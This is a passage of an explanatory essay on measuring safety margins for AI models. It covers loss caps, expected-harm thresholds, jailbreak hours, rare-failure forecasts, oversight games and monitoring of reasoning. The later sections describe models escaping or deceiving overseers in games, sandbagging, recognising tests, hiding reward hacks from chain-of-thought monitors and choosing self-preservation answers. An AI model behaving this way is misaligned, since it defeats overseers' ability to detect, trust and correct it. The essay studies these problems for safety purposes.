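Comparing loss per token between companies can also be misleading, because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60, but one divides it into 80 tokens and the other into 100. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so the first seems not to have reached Pachocki's range and the second seems to have passed it. People at OpenAI quickly replied that this is easy to fix by dividing by the number of words or characters instead.

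In December, Anthropic's chief science officer made more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the three drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

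Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. The limit is meant to preserve a margin of ability, but if it covered only pretraining it could make alignment worse, because it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

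OpenAI's chart supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone judging the margin by loss alone would have thought it had barely changed, even though models improved greatly in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, general ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A fourfold gap in task length that would otherwise close in 7 months might take about 14. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, since companies under a cap would put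 more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

Kaplan wants companies to keep measuring loss, but also to track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but someone would have to decide what to do when a model is well below the limit on one measure and over it on another. Engineers face the same question when a structure can fail in several ways, and they let the lowest factor of safety govern the design.

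### How much risk is acceptable?

Even with a better scale, a company or government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Building codes set a target chance of failure, which code writers could calibrate against existing buildings. The companies' cyber thresholds contain no such figure, although Google DeepMind's mentions expected harm without specifying an amount.

Reviews of company policies have found other gaps. METR's 2025 review of twelve published policies, cited by Anterola and colleagues, found that nine had capability thresholds, nine said how often the company would test, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and poorly justified. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.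 A company with a weak threshold can therefore claim to be about as safe as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to weaken theirs.

Their remedy is a common minimum that outsiders could check, while any company could adopt a stricter one. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would base it on expected harm. For each kind of attack, this is:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

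Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If society had decided to tolerate at most $400 million a year of added harm, the factor of safety would be 2.

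The method also allows for how a company releases the model, by multiplying the added harm by a number that is 1 for ordinary public access. It is lower for restricted access and can be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. With invented multipliers, the example works out like this:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
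| Approved customers only | 0.25 | $50 million | 8 |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | $200 million | 2 |
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $400 million | 1 |

This is a real factor of safety, with the same units in the numerator and denominator, and a company can raise it by restricting access. But it is very sensitive to its inputs. If the success rate with AI were 3% instead of 2%, the added harm under public access would be $350 million and the factor would fall from 2 to 1.14.

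Success rates can also jump when a model improves only a little. An attack with several steps fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If a model's chance of succeeding at each of five steps rises from 50% to 60%, its chance of completing the attack more than doubles, from 3% to 8%.

The real data are too rough for factors this small. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative guesses, to be replaced when better evidence exists. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

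Legislators have not set this tolerance either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but they don't specify how unlikely companies must make such an event.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the pace of progress instead of expected harm. An assessor would establish the normal trend from how fast AI has been improving, then check whether a new model breaks it. They think this threshold would cover what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each say about this risk. Much would depend on the years used to set the normal trend. If time horizons were already doubling every 3.6 months in those years, they could keep growing tenfold a year without crossing the threshold.

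## Measuring a margin in how a model behaves

A capability threshold limits how much harm a model could do. A margin for alignment would instead have to measure how much worse conditions could get before a well-behaved model began to behave badly. Researchers have at least five ways to measure something like this.

| Measure | Load | Strength | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Largest change an attacker can make to an input | Largest change that provably leaves the answer the same | Distance between inputs |
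| Effort to defeat safeguards | Time attackers will spend | Time an expert needs to succeed | Hours |
| Rare failures | Requests the model will receive | Requests before a failure is likely | Requests |
| Oversight | A model's skill at evading its overseer | The overseer's skill at catching it | Rating points |
| Resistance to pressure or training | Most pressure or harmful training expected | Amount that changes the model's conduct | None agreed |

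### Certified robustness

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how much an attacker can alter an image without changing a classifier's answer. At the time, no other method of this kind worked on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

Instead of classifying a photograph once, a smoothed classifier adds random noise to it many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. Suppose 98% of the copies of one photograph come out as "dog" and 2% as "bear". A small alteration to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of them must still come out as "dog". Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. The answer can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than a radius R:

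R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and pA and pB are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, much as engineers convert a failure probability into β. With a σ of 0.5, the dog photograph has a radius of 0.25 × (2.05 + 2.05) = 1.03. If attackers could alter the photograph by at most 0.5, the factor of safety would be about 2.

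To find the size of an alteration, researchers square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by its full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the range each. The results on ImageNet were:

| Radius | Photographs classified correctly without an attack | Photographs classified correctly, with proof to this radius | Noise (σ) |
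|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A classifier needs more noise to withstand larger changes, and the added noise makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs. A classifier that labeled every photograph a dog would have an unlimited radius, so the radius means little unless researchers also report the accuracy.

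Another limit, described in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), is that the usual kind of noise certifies the same distance in every direction, although some directions may matter much more than others. Researchers have extended smoothing to other shapes and have also proved limits on what it can do.

The idea is awkward to apply to language models because it's hard to say what counts as a small change to text. "Delete the backups" and "don't delete the backups" differ by one word, but a model should respond to them in opposite ways. Researchers could count altered words as the distance and certify a narrow yes-or-no answer, such as whether a filter blocks a request. But someone trying to get past the filter can write a completely new request instead of changing a few words in a blocked one, so there is no largest expected change to compare with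 the radius.

### Hours to defeat the safeguards

Testers can measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many such requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, compares two leading systems released six months apart. UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than 7 hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long.

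If attackers gave up after an hour, the newer system would have a factor of safety of about 7. But the experts used an already public vulnerability to break the older system, while they had to invent an attack on the newer one. Once somebody publishes that attack, the next person may need only minutes, and the factor could drop below 1 without any change to the model.

Attackers' hours also add up. A thousand people who each try for half an hour spend 500 hours between them. Many would repeat the same simple attempts, so the load is less than 500 hours, but it is still more than the half hour one typical attacker spends.

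How long a jailbreak takes depends heavily on what the attackers want. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that UK AISI's testers needed 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight systems, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), testers later took about 6 hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

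These times are breaking strengths, like the load that snapped the 777's wings, because UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. They come from small groups of skilled people, so another team might be much faster or slower.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them. This is encouraging because developers can increase this margin with more work, roughly as a builder can use thicker steel.

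Expert hours may not remain a useful unit, though. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the search for jailbreaks, testers will have to report the cost of running it as well as the time people spend.

Months may be a more useful unit for this margin. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it. The report put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, and anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded. On those figures, even perfect safeguards on the best closed model would delay widespread misuse of a new ability by only four to eight months.

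All these figures measure resistance to people who want to misuse a model. A model could resist every jailbreak and still delete a customer's files on its own initiative.

### Rare failures

A failure that needs no attacker may be too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and it never deletes files without permission. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model run a million times a day would fail about 300 times daily.

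Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. The developer would need 3 million runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails less than once in a million runs. The same arithmetic gives Littlewood and Strigini's estimate of billions of failure-free hours for aircraft equipment.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test. Testers usually send a request and record whether the response is bad. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the request will produce a bad response, because a request that has always had a harmless reply may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful one. They then use extreme-value theory, with which flood engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from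 a few decades of river records. The method works like this:

1. Estimate the probability p of a bad response for each test request.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests the model will receive in use.

If the straight line holds, the logarithm of p for the worst request shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a bad response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will go on falling by a third:

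| Requests | Exponent | Chance that the worst request produces a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared the forecasts with the remaining requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. Fitting a lognormal curve to the whole sample underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value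 method, so the typical requests were a poor guide to the worst ones.

A tenfold error is large by engineering standards. If a developer tolerates a probability of 5 in 10,000 and the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the factor of safety is 5. If the true probability is ten times the forecast, the factor is 0.5.

Measuring the margin in number of requests is also misleading if failures occur at random. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million requests on average, and its developer expects 2 million requests before the next update. The factor of safety is 5, but there is still an 18% chance of at least one failure before the update. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a factor of about 100.

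The forecasts assume that the requests a model receives in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it, but they did not study either change. They also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

### Overseers and the models they watch

Developers can tolerate more failures if something catches them in time. They often use one AI model to monitor another, and the overseer may be the weaker of the two. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances fall as the gap in ability grows. They measured skill in Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the overseer's chance of winning is:

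chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the other model's rating at evading the overseer minus the overseer's rating at catching it. With equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning, and with a gap of 400 points it has a 9% chance. Because Elo ratings have no natural zero, the margin has to be a difference instead of a ratio. An overseer needs a lead of about 800 points to win 99% of the time and about 1,200 to win 99.9%.

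Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program, and the overseer inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer tries to stop it. A third model decides what happens.

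A weak overseer can oversee a much stronger model indirectly, by overseeing a slightly stronger one that then oversees the next, and so on up the chain. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time work together only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. Their estimates are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, as rated by people who compare chatbots' answers.

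| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates leave no margin at a gap of 400 points. Even the figure for Debate is poor, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The choice of task could improve the overseers' chances. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mostly because stronger models wrote malicious code that worked, rather than code that was harder to spot.

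The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models deceived their overseers because the researchers told them to. A model that invents a clever escape in a story may not be able to carry it out. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how oversight might weaken as the gap grows than of how often it would fail in a real company.

Even a low failure rate adds up if the danger recurs. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to 50%. If each new generation of models had a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, and a generation arrived every six months, the half-life would be about 3.3 years.

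Real overseers can often read a model's reasoning as well, because many models write it out before they act, in what is known as a chain of thought. OpenAI found that monitors that read this reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity could do more without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning could give models more control over what they write. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its own tests.

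Researchers might be able to turn this into a margin. Suppose the easiest seriously harmful plan takes as much reasoning as a 60-minute puzzle, and a model can solve only 10-minute puzzles without writing anything down. The factor of safety against silent planning would be 6. Researchers would have to show that the puzzles and the plan need the same kind of reasoning. The factor would also shrink as models became able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

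### Pressure and further training

The closest equivalent to loading a wing until it breaks is to put a model under increasing pressure, or train it further in a harmful direction, until its behavior changes.

Training is the easier of the two to measure. Suppose a model keeps refusing harmful requests until someone trains it on 1,000 examples of agreeing to them. If the developer expects at most 100 such examples to enter later training by accident, the factor of safety is 10. This calculation assumes that all examples are equally effective, but someone who picked them carefully might need far fewer.

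The margin against deliberate retraining looks small, because anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals. Attackers may also be able to plant harmful examples in the training data that developers collect. UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in October 2025 that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial test of pressure in ordinary use. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what job to do and what personality to adopt. They asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under different prompts. Each question had one answer in which the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

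Jones and colleagues then forecast the probability that the model would choose the bad answer under the worst prompt in a large set. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal method. In the cases that matter most, when no prompt in the small sample had pushed the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points.

So researchers can partly predict how badly the worst set of instructions will affect a model. But the experiment has no scale of pressure, so nobody can say that one prompt pushes a model toward self-preservation twice as hard as another. Researchers could use something with a unit, such as how much money an employer would lose if the model refused to cheat, or how many times a user repeats a demand. If a model refused to cheat until $1 million was at stake, and its job never involved more than $100,000, it would have a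 factor of safety of 10 against that pressure. But it might still give in to a user who asked politely ten times. Its answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

### Models that recognize tests

Most of these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. UK AISI reports that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. When told to, they can also do badly on dangerous tasks while performing as usual on harmless ones, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted in the tests it describes, which cover models released up to October 2025.

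Test recognition would greatly weaken the rule of three. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Only the tests it fails to recognize then provide any evidence about how it behaves in use. For 10,000 clean runs, the limits become:

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Useful runs | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
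| None | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit | Up to 1,000,000 |

Sandbagging could distort the other measures too. A strong model that played the oversight games badly on purpose would make its overseers look better than they were. A model under further training could act as if the training had changed it, then return to its old behavior once deployed. Certified robustness is the exception, because the proof covers every change within the radius and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

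Testers can look for sandbagging directly. UK AISI tried monitors, which read a model's output and reasoning, and probes, which check its internal activity for signs of sandbagging. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Monitors in particular can mistake an honest error for a deliberate one, and models make more honest errors on hard tasks.

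Another approach is to show that a model isn't capable of fooling its testers. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out its circumstances and get around oversight. If it can't, it very likely can't scheme successfully in use, and there is more reason to trust its good behavior elsewhere. The company made this argument for what were then its latest Gemini models. The argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it stops holding as models improve, and a model that was already good at deception could fail the tests on purpose.

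Safety assessments now routinely address this problem. For example, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Scores that improve while conduct does not

A measure can also become misleading if developers train a model to do well on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

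Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

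In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start and the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. Its reasoning would have left out 112 hacks at the start and about 459 at the end. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would miss four times as many hacks by the end, while a developer who counted suspicious words would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

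Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had also found that penalizing bad thoughts doesn't stop all misbehavior and can make a model hide its intent. OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of the most advanced models.

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only on a model's outputs can also obscure its reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes ways to reduce both effects.

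Earlier work by engineers can make a later test misleading, as it did with the Comet's test fuselage. A developer could block the jailbreaks that one team of testers uses, so that team would need more hours to find one that works, but other people might not be slowed down at all. Training a model on the test requests could produce thousands of clean runs without improving how it handles unfamiliar requests. An overseer that had practiced on the same few games could get a high rating and still miss a new trick.

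Sometimes developers need a measure that doesn't exist yet. Cheng pointed out in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

### What a checkable margin would state

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by one model, Claude Opus 4. The report gives a cutoff date for its evidence, 20 August 2025, about two months before Anthropic finished it. It also includes reviews by an internal team and by METR. Outsiders checking a numerical margin would need that kind of information and more:

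- The exact failure. Testers can count how often a model deletes files without permission, but not how often it "is misaligned".
- The highest failure rate the developer will tolerate, and the number and kinds of requests it expects.
- The version of the model, with its instructions, tools and monitors.
- How many tests the developer ran, where the requests came from and how hard the testers tried to make the model fail.
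- The confidence level, and how far the developer extrapolated beyond the tests.
- How often the model may have recognized a test, and how the developer estimated this.
- Whether any training rewarded the model for doing well on the same measure.
- The date or the change to the system after which the figure no longer applies.

The tolerated failure rate may be the hardest of these to get. Cheng observed in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of priority safety goals had no goal for alignment.

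With all this information, a developer could make a claim that someone else could test. It might report that its coding assistant had completed 3 million tasks, sampled from last month's customers, without deleting a file it had no permission to delete. With 95% confidence, the failure rate would be below 1 in a million. If the developer tolerated 5 in a million, the factor of safety would be at least 5. If the model could have recognized half of the tasks as tests, the upper limit on the failure rate would double and the factor would fall to 2.5.

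An outside tester could then run the same version on 3 million new tasks from the same source. If the failure rate is below 1 in a million, the tester should see about three failures at most. Eight or more would be strong evidence that the developer's figure was wrong.
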